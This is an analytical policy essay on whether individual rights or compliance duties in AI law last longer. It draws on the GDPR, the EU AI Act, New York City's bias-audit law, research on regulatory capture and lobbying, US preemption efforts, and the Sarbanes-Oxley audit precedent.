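# Do Individual Rights or Compliance Duties Last Longer in AI Law?

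## The two kinds of obligation and how to measure whether they last

Many laws on artificial intelligence cover software that makes or influences decisions about people, such as who gets a job interview, a loan or benefits. Many of these laws contain both individual rights and compliance duties. An individual right is a legal entitlement that a person affected by an AI system can invoke, such as the right to an explanation or to human review of a decision. A compliance duty legally requires a company to carry out a procedure, such as a risk assessment, an audit or a report, whether or not anyone complains. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, includes a right concerning automated decisions, meaning decisions about a person that software makes wholly or largely by itself. The EU's AI Act of 2024 consists mainly of duties on companies.

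Companies have an interest in weakening or delaying AI laws and in seeing them go unenforced, and lawmakers have already revised several. Anyone drafting a new AI law therefore has reason to ask whether rights or duties last longer. Durability here means how well an obligation keeps its text, start date, enforcement and effect on conduct as time passes and opponents push back.

### One rejected applicant, two laws

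Suppose a woman applies for a job at a large company. Software scores her CV below a cut-off and sends her a rejection without a recruiter opening the file.

Under a right to human review like the one in the GDPR, nothing further happens until she acts. She has to learn, or guess, that software turned her down, and then ask the employer to have a person look again. She can add her own account of her experience and contest the result. The employer breaks the law if it ignores or refuses her. The GDPR's chapter on remedies, published on EUR-Lex, then gives her several ways to enforce the right. She can complain to the data protection authority, and if the authority fails to handle the complaint or leaves her without news for three months, she can take it to court. She can sue the employer directly, in a country where it has an establishment or, if it is a private company, in the country where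 she lives. She can also have a non-profit group bring the case for her. If she wins, she gets a review by a person, who may reject her again, and compensation for any damage the breach caused her, financial or not.

The same employer could instead have a duty to commission a yearly bias audit, as under New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021. A bias audit is an independent audit, meaning a check by an outside party against a stated standard, that compares how the software treats candidates of different sexes and ethnic groups. The employer must act before the applicant sends her CV. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. Its web page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, invites the public to report employers who skip the audit, so the applicant can send in a tip, but the department decides what to do with it. Under a city rule reproduced in American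 Legal Publishing's online edition of the code, an employer breaches the rule if it keeps using a tool more than a year after its last audit. Kramer Levin's law firm alert *New York City's New AI Bias Law Is About to Take Effect* notes that the sanction is a civil monetary penalty, which neither compensates the applicant nor reverses her rejection.

Whether an employer breaches the audit duty therefore does not depend on how the software treated her. An employer with a current audit can reject her for a bad reason and still satisfy the audit law, though the rejection may breach discrimination law. An employer whose audit lapsed last week is in breach even if every rejection since then was sound. The right to review can address her own rejection but miss a wider pattern, because it covers only decisions that somebody contests. An auditor with all the records can see that the software passes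 over women at twice the rate of men, but an applicant cannot see this from her own rejection letter.

### What Article 22 of the GDPR provides

In Europe, Article 22 of the GDPR gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on her or affects her in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract between her and the company, if EU or national law authorises it, or if she has explicitly consented. A company that relies on a contract or consent must still let her at least obtain human intervention, put her point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises the decision must contain suitable safeguards, but Article 22 does not list minimum safeguards for this case. Stricter conditions apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as data about health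 or ethnic origin.

Because of the word "solely", the article on its face does not apply if a recruiter weighs the software's score against other factors and then rejects the applicant. It does not specify how much weighing is enough.

EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, reads Article 22 as a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Irish Data Protection Commission's public summary, *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, supports this reading, since it describes solely automated decisions as permitted only within the three exceptions. On that reading, the employer breaks the law when its software rejects someone outside the exceptions, whether or not she objects. The ban then works much like a duty on the company, and she has to request only the human review. If Article 22 were instead a right that people had to claim, companies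 could let software decide until somebody objected. A single sentence of drafting can therefore make an obligation work much more like a duty or much more like a right.

### What the AI Act requires of high-risk systems

The AI Act sorts software by the harm it can do. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and leaves most software alone. Its heaviest rules for AI applications cover high-risk systems, meaning those whose use can seriously affect people. Colorado's 2024 law also uses this term. The European Commission's overview gives CV-sorting software, credit scoring, exam scoring and the automated examination of visa applications as examples.

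The duties fall on two companies. The provider, which develops the software, must assess and reduce its risks, use good-quality data to limit discriminatory results, make sure the system logs its activity, and document it in enough detail for the authorities to check. It must also give clear information to the companies that will use the system, make human oversight possible, and reach a high level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The deployer, here the employer, has lighter duties, listed in the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must follow the provider's instructions, put competent and trained people in charge of oversight, monitor the system's performance, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system on them.

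Both laws therefore give a person a role alongside the software. Under the GDPR, the applicant can demand that this person consider her own case. The AI Act requires the employer to appoint an overseer whether or not an applicant asks, but the overseer need never read her CV.

The European Commission's *Article 43* sets out the conformity assessment rules that legislators passed in 2024. Under these rules, providers of hiring software assess their own compliance without an outside body, although the Commission can later bring in outside assessors. On this one point, the EU statute is milder than New York's. National market surveillance authorities, which police product safety, enforce the duties. The reference site Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* puts the maximum for most company fines at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

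### What the obligation is, and who enforces it

Debates about AI law often conflate what an obligation requires with how it is enforced. The obligation may be a right that a person can invoke or a procedure that a company must follow. Either can be enforced through a private right of action, which lets a person sue over a breach without waiting for a public authority, or through public enforcement by a regulator or attorney general. All four combinations exist, though some laws pair rights with private lawsuits and duties with public enforcement.

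| | The affected person can go to court | A public authority enforces |
|---|---|---|
| **Individual right** | GDPR, Article 22: limits on automated decisions, with human review. The person can complain, sue and claim compensation. | EU AI Act, Article 86: an explanation of a decision that relied on a high-risk system. The person can complain to the market surveillance authority. |
| **Compliance duty** | GDPR, Article 35: an impact assessment before risky processing of personal data. A person whom the breach harms can claim compensation. | New York City, Local Law 144: a yearly bias audit of hiring software. The city seeks penalties. |

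The GDPR entries belong in the left-hand column because a person can sue, but regulators also enforce both articles. They can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for violating people's rights under Article 22. The maximum fine for failing to carry out an impact assessment is half that, €10 million or 2%.

Article 35 requires an employer to carry out an impact assessment before it lets software make significant decisions about people based on a systematic and extensive evaluation of them. The assessment must describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and the measures against them. The rejected applicant cannot demand an assessment. She can claim compensation if its absence caused her damage, but she would have to show that she lost the job because the assessment was missing, so few people may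 be able to enforce the duty in practice.

Article 86 of the AI Act creates an individual right in a statute made up mostly of duties. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person significantly affected by a decision can obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, unless another EU law already gives her that right. If the deployer refuses, she can complain to the market surveillance authority. The AI Act has no counterpart to the GDPR's right to sue the company, although national law may let her sue.

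In *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation*, Mei and Sag (2025) argue that rights in the GDPR and the AI Act are tools for managing risk and keeping institutions stable. They write that most scholars instead believe a commitment to fundamental rights drives EU technology law, a view they associate above all with the law professor Anu Bradford. Mei and Sag may be right about motives, but a legislature's motives don't determine the form its obligations take. A legislature that cares mostly about stability can still let a job applicant sue, and one devoted to rights can leave all enforcement to a regulator. For durability, what matters is what a rejected applicant can do under the law.

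### Four tests of durability

An obligation lasts in the full sense if its text stays in the law, its start date is not postponed, someone enforces it, and the companies it binds change their conduct.

The text test covers definitions and exceptions as well as the main sentence, because they fix how far an obligation reaches and a legislature can hollow out a right by editing them alone. The Commission proposed to recast Article 22 of the GDPR so that it would no longer be a prohibition with exceptions, but member states left the change out of a draft compromise, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. Even without that change, Article 23 lets national legislatures restrict the rights in Articles 12 to 22 by statute for listed public purposes, including economic and financial interests, if the restriction is necessary and proportionate. Article 23 does not extend to the impact assessments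 in Article 35. In the United States, a state law can also lose its force without being edited if federal law displaces it, which is called preemption.

The start date is easier to observe. The *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), shows that the duties for systems such as hiring software were delayed by sixteen months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. New York's audit law was also delayed, by about six months according to Crowell & Moring's *NYC Releases FAQs on Automated Employment Decision Law* (2023), and then took effect. A single delay is a partial failure, and how serious it is depends on whether the new date holds.

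The evidence of enforcement is complaints, investigations, fines and judgments. Individuals and a regulator can both enforce a right that has a private right of action, so it can survive the loss of either enforcer. A duty that only a regulator enforces depends on that regulator's budget and will, so it is more exposed to regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the regulated industry's interests over the public's. Few cases may also mean that companies are complying, so a low count proves little until someone has examined their conduct.

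Conduct is the hardest to measure and matters most to the applicant. An employer can commission the audit, publish the summary and still use the same cut-off. It can add a recruiter who approves every rejection in a few seconds. It can also stop using the software, which does change its conduct, though perhaps not in the way legislators wanted.

An obligation's text can survive unchanged while the obligation does badly on every other measure, so statute books alone are a poor record of durability. For example, an audit law might keep the same wording for ten years while the city council twice postpones its start date. Once the law applies, the agency might wait for complaints that never arrive, because applicants cannot see whether an audit took place. Some employers might pay for audits and file them unread, while others do nothing. A right could fail in the same way if its text stays intact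 but rejected applicants never learn that software made the decision, and so never ask for a review.

### Harms that fall on everyone at once

The same question arises for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, but here there is no rejected applicant. Under the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models that may pose systemic risks must assess and mitigate those risks, and since August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has had the power to demand documents, evaluate models, require corrections and impose fines. In the table's terms, this is a compliance duty with public enforcement. If a model helped someone shut down a region's hospitals or power supply, no one would have received an individual decision to contest beforehand, and compensation could come too late or exceed what the developer could pay. An individual right would have little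 to apply to in such a case. One GDPR provision might carry over. Article 80 lets member states allow public-interest groups to go to a regulator or a court without any individual's mandate, though not to claim compensation. Compliance duties also have a problem here. Drawing on the regulation scholar Julia Black, Fry (2025) argues in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* that some AI technologies are so uncertain that nobody can calculate the probability or the impact of the harm. A developer can still complete a risk assessment for such a technology, and a regulator can accept it, without either knowing how large the risk is.

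## What theory and studies of lobbying predict

### How an industry comes to shape its own rules

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often want regulation and tend to get the version they want. A licensing rule, for instance, keeps new competitors out. His argument is about who has enough at stake to act. A company that sells hiring software may depend on one clause in an AI law, and it will pay lawyers to track that clause for years. Each applicant the software scores loses only a little if the clause is weakened, so hardly any of them will write to a legislator about it. The gap in attention widens after the law passes, as the public moves on to other subjects.

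*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives three reasons why AI is especially prone to regulatory capture: the technology changes quickly, companies know far more about it than regulators do, and resources are concentrated in a few firms. Officials who know they lack expertise look for people who have it, and those people often work for the companies. Their advice can therefore favour the companies even without corruption.

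*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, defines capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers. Influence alone, such as giving a regulator true and useful information, is therefore not capture. The definition is sensible but hard to apply, because people disagree about what the public interest is. The AI policy experts interviewed for the paper named 14 different goals for regulating general-purpose AI.

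Regulatory capture can strengthen compliance duties on paper or weaken them. On Stigler's account, large companies would defend the duties, since an audit costs a small rival proportionally more. The duties would then stay in the law, in a form that suits large companies. If companies mostly want fewer rules, they will lobby to weaken the duties. Most of the experts in the interview study expected weak regulation or none, and only three discussed companies using AI rules against competitors. One of those three thought barriers to entry were irrelevant when a single training run costs a billion dollars. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that companies could capture a central AI regulator, but adds that large technology firms have often exploited existing rules instead of seeking new barriers. Erosion of the duties therefore looks like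 the more likely danger, at least for now.

### The case for rights

Supporters of individual rights argue first that rights have more enforcers. Lobbyists can reach the politicians who set an agency's budget and choose its leaders, but if rejected applicants can also sue, a company has to defeat or settle with each of them, and new ones keep coming. This is an argument for a private right of action, so it favours rights only where the law lets people sue over rights and leaves duties to regulators.

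Courts are also harder to lobby. Judges do not meet privately with one side, and they have to give reasons for their rulings. US federal judges keep their posts for life, but many state judges have to win elections, and companies have an advantage in any court because they appear there repeatedly. The legal scholar Marc Galanter explained in 1974 that a repeat defendant can settle the cases it expects to lose and fight those likely to set a helpful precedent, while a one-time plaintiff cares mainly about her own case. Courts also apply a right only as the statute words it, so lobbyists who want to narrow it can go to the legislature.

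Rights may also be harder to repeal, because repeal takes something away from voters. The political scientist Paul Pierson studied Ronald Reagan's and Margaret Thatcher's attempts to cut welfare programmes and concluded in 1994 that both leaders achieved much less than they wanted, in large part because the people who received benefits defended them. A duty to write a risk assessment has no such recipients to defend it. But an applicant who has never heard of her right to human review will not miss it the way a pensioner misses part of a payment, so Pierson's reasoning fits rights that many people knowingly use.

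The main weakness of individual rights is that the affected person has to spend time, and often money, enforcing them against a company that holds all the records. Most rejected job applicants would sensibly apply for another job instead, so a right can remain unchanged in the law for decades but rarely be used.

Mei and Sag compare EU and US law in five fields, from data privacy to misinformation, and argue that EU rights are tools for managing risk. If they are right, legislators who come to see growth or competitiveness as the larger concern can rebalance a right as they would adjust a reporting threshold. But a government that uses a right to limit conflict between competing interests also has a reason not to change it.

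### An example with several enforcers

A simple formula shows how much extra enforcers might be worth. Let each enforcer *i* have a probability *p*ᵢ of punishing a given breach. If the enforcers act independently, the chance that at least one of them punishes it is

1 − ∏(1 − *p*ᵢ),

which is one minus the chance that all of them miss it.

Suppose, for illustration, that an agency has a 10% chance of punishing an employer that ignores requests for human review, and three rejected applicants each have a 5% chance. The chance that all four fail is 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.77, so the employer faces punishment about 23% of the time. If the industry captures the agency and the agency's chance drops to 1%, the combined chance falls to about 15%, a loss of about one-third of the deterrent. If only the agency could punish the employer, the chance would fall from 10% to 1%, a loss of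 nine-tenths.

The result depends heavily on its least realistic assumption, that applicants succeed or fail independently. They rarely do; for example, if the employer never discloses that it uses software, none of them sues. If the breach comes to light only one time in ten, and each applicant then has a 50% chance of winning, each still has a 5% chance overall, but their successes now cluster in the same few cases. The table shows how this changes the combined chance.

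| Illustrative case | Agency at 10% | Agency captured, at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Agency alone | 10% | 1% |
| Agency and three applicants who act independently | 22.8% | 15.1% |
| Agency and three applicants who learn of the breach together, one time in ten | 17.9% | 9.7% |
| Agency and three applicants who always win or lose together | 14.5% | 6.0% |
| Applicants who can win only after the agency has punished the breach | 10% | 1% |

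The bottom row describes lawsuits that follow an agency's findings because private people can't get the evidence themselves, so capturing the agency also disables the private enforcers. A legislature can do much the same with one vote to abolish the right to sue, and a court can do it with one ruling that makes all such claims harder to bring. Having many potential plaintiffs protects far better against a captured agency than against a hostile legislature.

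The formula also leaves out the size of the penalty. If the captured agency still has a 1% chance of imposing a €1 million fine, the employer's expected cost is €10,000. Three applicants with a 5% chance each of winning €5,000 add only €750. Class actions, in which many people sue together, can make private claims the larger cost, and so can fixed damages for each violation. Without either, even a large number of enforcers may add little to the employer's expected cost.

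Private enforcement is weakest before anyone has been harmed. Suppose the employer has skipped its bias audit but hasn't yet rejected anybody. The three applicants have no claim, so their probabilities are zero and the formula gives only the agency's figure, 10%, or 1% after capture. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people whom a company had exposed only to a risk of future harm could not sue it for damages in federal court. State courts can allow such suits, and a legislature can let public-interest groups sue without a victim. Without either of these, there is no protection from having many enforcers while harm can still be prevented.

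### The case for compliance duties

If the law requires hiring software to be tested before it is used, an inspector can ask for the audit report before the hiring round begins, and no applicant has to understand statistics or risk her reputation with future employers. An audit may also be the only way to find harms that show up across thousands of decisions.

Duties also create work for compliance officers, auditors, consultants who run training courses, and vendors of software to manage the documents. These people have reason to oppose repeal, and unlike job applicants, they have professional associations to do it through. Companies that have already paid for compliance may join them. A former congressional staffer whom Wei and colleagues interviewed thought that large companies might want a law to codify what they already do, because it would force competitors to do the same at little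 cost to the large companies.

This support takes time to build. Before a duty starts to apply, few companies have spent much on it and few auditors depend on it. Opponents therefore have good reason to seek a delay early, as happened with the AI Act's high-risk duties. The support is also for keeping the procedure. An auditor who wants the yearly audit to continue has no particular reason to want it stricter, and may have reason to keep it easy for the clients who pay for it.

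### When paperwork replaces substance

The sociologist Lauren Edelman explained how this can make a law ineffective without changing its text. She studied American employers after the civil rights laws of the 1960s, which banned discrimination without spelling out what employers had to do. Employers set up equal-opportunity offices, written policies and internal complaint procedures, and personnel managers and lawyers presented these as what the law required. Judges then began to treat a policy or complaint procedure as evidence that the employer had not discriminated, often without asking whether it worked. Employers had in effect helped to set the standard by which courts judged them. With several co-authors, Edelman examined federal employment decisions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly deferred to these policies and procedures.

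Ari Waldman, a law professor, applied the argument to privacy law in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020). Privacy statutes require measures such as impact assessments and "privacy by design" but leave much of their meaning open. Waldman found that companies hand the work to compliance staff and outside vendors, who turn broad legal requirements into checklists and software products. They tend to ask whether the company can show that it complied rather than whether users have more privacy.

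Critics usually aim this argument at compliance duties, and it applies most directly to them because they consist of procedures. But Edelman's main evidence came from a law that let workers sue. Private lawsuits did not prevent symbolic compliance, and independent courts ended up endorsing it. Employers could also comply symbolically with a right to human review. An employer whose recruiters barely look at the rejections could still show a judge a written review policy.

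Paz's *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) extends the criticism to risk-based AI regulation. Companies adapt to the categories in a law, for example by splitting a high-risk system into modules that each fall below the threshold, or by passing the risk to a customer. Compliance can then rise while the harm moves somewhere less visible. Paz also suggests that the companies with the most compliance staff may be the best at managing appearances. The paper is a theoretical argument without data, so it describes how duties could fail but not how often they do.

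The AI Act gives companies another way to influence their high-risk duties, because it leaves much of the meaning of those duties to technical standards. For instance, providers must reduce risk to an "acceptable" level, but the Act does not fix how much bias is acceptable. In May 2023 the European Commission asked two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to work out the details. A company that follows the resulting "harmonised standards" is presumed to comply with the law, so whoever writes them has a large say in what the duties mean.

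Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found 143 people who publicly claimed to sit on JTC 21, the joint committee writing the standards (*Bias baked in*, 2025). Of these, 54 represented companies and 24 consultancies, together 55%. Academia and think tanks had 23 members and civil society 13. Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees on the committee. The Commission accepted that industry forms the majority, called this a functional feature of highly technical standards, and said that civil society was better represented than in other areas of safety regulation.

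The count relies largely on LinkedIn because CEN and CENELEC do not publish a membership list, and people who advertise their committee work may differ from those who don't. Industry also has a majority only if consultants are counted with it, since companies alone made up 38%. But the number of seats may understate corporate influence, because a multinational can join the national standards body of every country where it has a branch. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries who voiced similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager.

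The committee's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, told the campaign group that standards bodies tend to focus on process, which makes it harder to enforce an outcome. A provider could follow every step for detecting bias and still sell a biased system. Karen Yeung and a co-author, Shaw, therefore want the Commission to take charge of politically contested standards itself, through "common specifications", according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*.

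Corporate Europe Observatory also complained about the Commission's oversight of the process to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. In a letter to the Commission's president, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the Ombudsman thanked the Commission for clarifying how it monitors the committee. The case record published with the reply of the European Commission (2026) records an outcome of no maladministration found, dated 25 November 2026. That finding does not settle whether companies have too much influence over the standards, since an industry majority can arise without anyone breaking a rule.

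Private auditors face similar pressure. Some of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that AI auditors are independent enough, partly because auditors attend the same events as the companies they check. Companies have fewer ways to exert this kind of influence over a right, because a right does not depend on an auditor or a technical standard.

### What studies of lobbying found

Wei and colleagues interviewed their experts in 17 sessions in January and February 2024. The group included current and former congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, mostly in the United States. The researchers left out anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed each interviewee a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most.

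Interviewees identified agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions policymakers discuss, in 15 of the 17 interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence through academic research in 10 and control over information in 9. Only one interviewee mentioned deliberate obstruction of procedures. Most did not think companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. The researchers chose interviewees for their expertise and through referrals, so the counts show what this group worried about and don't measure how often each tactic succeeds. The interviews also predate most enforcement of AI law, which may be why enforcement came up so little.

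According to figures the study cites from other sources, the number of US lobbyists working on AI rose by 120% from 2022 to 2023, and industry had hired 85% of them. Companies also accounted for 77% of the registered meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission held in 2023.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) drew up a list of 27 capture mechanisms and applied it to 100 news articles, 25 from their own collection and 75 from Reuters coverage around three international AI summits. They recorded 249 instances. Disregarding existing laws and interpreting them contentiously both ranked among the ten most common mechanisms. These two mechanisms matter for durability because a company that fails to get the statute it wants can still resist the law once it is in force.

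The numbers are uncertain. Two people read each article, and at first they chose identical mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 and had none in common for 35. They settled the differences by discussion. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles the researchers collected themselves but in 3% of the Reuters sample, so the choice of articles strongly affects the result. Birhane and colleagues say they do not measure how much capture occurs.

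Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested a narrower idea called information capture, in which companies overwhelm regulators with technical information. When a US agency proposes a rule or asks for information, anyone can send written comments. The researchers analysed 2,664 substantial comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests, using a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. Among comments of equal length, those from businesses cited less evidence than others. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and more law. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the view that public comments alone allow information capture.

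This is useful counter-evidence, but it covers the most open lobbying channel. Regulators can check a company's comment against the others, which they can't do with a dinner conversation. The study also counts citations, but a company may not need them to influence a rule. Earlier research that Tran and colleagues review found that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, have a disproportionate influence on final rules. If so, their influence rests on something other than the evidence they cite, such as their resources or their importance to the economy.

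Companies and investors are now spending on elections as well. Birhane and colleagues report that a new super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums independently of candidates, has pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote industry-friendly policies. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman. Such spending influences who sits in the legislature, which controls the text and start date of both rights and duties.

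None of these studies separates lobbying against rights from lobbying against duties, so they can't show directly whether rights or duties last longer. But most of the influence they document targets the people who write rules, and having many private enforcers doesn't protect against that.

### Whether preemption threatens one kind more

In the United States, companies that lose in a state legislature can ask the federal government to override the state's law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing their laws on AI models, AI systems and automated decision systems. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a revised version of the ban. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that by November Republican lawmakers were circulating new language to block enforcement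 of state AI laws.

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. Such an order instructs federal officials and cannot by itself displace a state statute, so Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, asked the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered burdensome, and directed officials to make some broadband grants conditional on a state's AI laws. Six months later, Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, found that states were increasingly passing AI laws anyway while Congress had stalled. But after governors vetoed or otherwise derailed broad bills, including some that would have held developers accountable for bias, legislators turned to narrower bills on chatbots that talk to children, employers' use of AI, and developers' precautions against catastrophes.

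In June 2026, House members released the Great American AI Act, which Kelley (2026) describes as bipartisan in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. The 269-page proposal would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours, and labour unions and consumer advocates opposed it.

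GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the preempted laws as those "related to AI development". A state law that makes a frontier developer publish a safety plan clearly fits that description. A right to have an employer reconsider a rejection concerns how a company uses AI, so a court might well let it stand. The June proposal would therefore endanger state compliance duties on developers more than individual rights, though it would replace those duties with a federal audit duty. The 2025 ban, which named automated decision systems, would have suspended both kinds of law.

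Other federal objections concern what a law protects more than the form it takes. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, July 2026) describes a federal proposal that mentions Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination". Colorado had already repealed that law, which xAI had challenged in court. An administration that objects to anti-discrimination rules for AI will presumably do so whether applicants can invoke the rules or auditors check compliance.

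A law's form matters more when companies challenge it in court. A company that wants to block a state law before it takes effect normally sues the official who enforces it. In July 2026 xAI sued Minnesota's attorney general over a ban on AI tools that generate intimate images of people, which carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue, and xAI appealed. If only private people can enforce a law, there may be no official to sue. Largely for this reason, the Supreme Court in 2021 let abortion clinics pursue only a small part of their challenge to a Texas law that relied on private lawsuits. A private right of action can therefore make a law harder to block in advance. It doesn't protect the law from Congress, because a company can raise a federal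 preemption statute as a defence in every private suit.

Obligations that do not mention AI may be the most likely to survive preemption. The 2025 House ban exempted requirements under generally applicable laws that treat AI like any other technology. If the ban had become law, New York could not have enforced its bias audit requirement, but a rejected applicant could still have sued the employer under ordinary discrimination law.

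## How audit duties and rights to sue fared in other industries

Few AI-specific laws are more than five years old, so the longest records come from other fields. Political scientists have measured how often the US Congress changes its own laws, and several older American and European laws are similar enough to today's AI obligations to compare.

### How long statutes and programmes last

Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, studied how political conditions when a significant law passed, later politics, court decisions and features of the law itself are related to whether and how soon Congress amends it. They found that laws passed by diverse coalitions were less durable than laws passed by strong, unified ones. They also report on Grantome, a database of research grants, that Congress amends laws sooner if they passed under divided government,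 when the president's party does not control both chambers.

Repeals follow a different pattern. Eric Patashnik, a political scientist at Brown University, told Matt Grossmann on a Niskanen Center podcast that Congress is more likely to repeal a law that only the majority party supported. Congress thus seems more likely to amend a compromise but less likely to repeal it, perhaps because both parties have a stake in it and neither got the wording it wanted. The result on amendments may matter more for AI laws, since legislators rarely need a repeal to weaken an obligation, but it is a rough guide because an amendment can also strengthen a law.

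Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell studied federal programmes, mostly ones that hand out grants, loans or other aid. According to UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*, their data covered all 2,059 that began between 1971 and 2003, and programmes changed or ended more often when control of Congress switched parties. Patashnik summarised their estimates for Grossmann. In each of its first ten years, a programme has a 4 to 5% chance of changing substantially or ending, and about a 1% chance of ending outright. About 15% end within 20 years. If the yearly rate is constant, roughly 34 to 40% of programmes change substantially or end within a decade (1 − 0.96¹⁰ to 1 − 0.95¹⁰).

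Research on repeals also suggests that laws are at risk in their first decade. Jordan Ragusa and Nate Birkhead examined every bill introduced in Congress over 60 years. In *Undoing Past Policies*, Ragusa reports that repeal bills were the least likely of five types to pass either chamber. Repeals were most likely within ten years of a law's passage, and when a cohesive majority had just regained power after a long time without it. Ragusa adds that Congress can also undo a law by amending it, cutting its funding or letting it lapse.

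These datasets do not distinguish individual rights from compliance duties, and the programme data probably make both look safer than they are, because a grant has recipients who notice when it stops. Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* examines how reforms acquire such defenders, with cases including tax reform, farm subsidies, airline deregulation and emissions trading. The reforms that lasted broke up the old alignment of interests and led companies or consumers to make investments that were hard to reverse. Like Stigler, Patashnik expects trouble for policies with scattered beneficiaries and concentrated losers. Bias audits and little-used rights to human review both fit that description.

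The Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law, banned insurers from charging people more for existing illnesses. The ban was popular from the start and survived, but Congress cut the penalty for going without insurance to zero and repealed a tax on expensive health plans. This is some evidence that rights last longer, since people can recognise the ban as a protection of their own. However, the penalty fell on ordinary people, not companies, so its reduction is weak evidence about compliance duties.

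*How Long Do Policy Changes Matter?*, which mainly covers US state referendums, finds that policies last because attention to them fades, and finds no evidence that they build their own support. If that is correct, AI laws may not last in the same way, because the companies they bind will keep paying attention.

### The auditor's check in Sarbanes-Oxley

The closest precedent for an AI audit duty is section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at companies such as Enron and WorldCom. Section 404(a) makes a public company's managers assess its internal controls over financial reporting, the procedures that keep its accounts accurate, such as forbidding the employee who approves a payment from also recording it. Section 404(b) requires the company's outside auditor to examine the managers' assessment and report on it. The Securities and Exchange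 Commission (SEC), which regulates US public companies, enforces both.

Large companies began to comply in 2004. Small companies never had to pay for the auditor's check, because their deadline was postponed repeatedly and then they received a permanent exemption.

| Year | Who acted | What happened to the auditor's check |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Congress | Required it of public companies, with few exceptions |
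| 2003–2009 | SEC | Repeatedly postponed it for companies whose publicly traded shares were worth less than $75 million |
| 2010 | Congress, in the Dodd-Frank Act | Exempted those companies permanently |
| 2012 | Congress, in the JOBS Act | Exempted most newly listed companies for up to five years |
| 2020 | SEC | Exempted more companies with annual revenue under $100 million |
| 2026 | SEC, in a proposal | Would keep it only for the largest established companies |

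SEC (2020) exempted some companies from having an outside auditor attest to their controls, but they still had to maintain the controls and have managers assess them. An AI law that replaced independent audits with self-assessment would make the same change, and the company would still have a written assessment to show.

The latest step would be by far the largest. Georgiev (2026), a law professor who opposes the proposal, calculates that about 1,600 companies would lose the auditor's check, or 58% of those that now have it. By these figures, the duty's coverage would fall from about 2,760 companies to about 1,160, or from a little under half to about a fifth of the roughly 6,000 companies that file on domestic forms. But that fifth accounts for 93.5% of the value of publicly traded shares, according to the SEC estimate in the National Law Review, so an investor with a broad portfolio would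 keep most of the protection. A size threshold in an AI audit law would not protect job applicants as well, because a small vendor's software can score applicants for hundreds of employers.

Dodd-Frank exempted companies that are neither "accelerated" nor "large accelerated" filers, and the SEC defines both categories in its own rules. The agency can therefore shrink the audit duty by redefining a category, without Congress amending section 404(b), though Georgiev disputes that the SEC's authority stretches this far. Georgiev's examples include GE Vernova, an energy company with about $144 billion in publicly traded shares. It has the auditor's check now but would lose it, because the proposal requires 60 months of reporting history and the company became independent of General Electric only in 2024.

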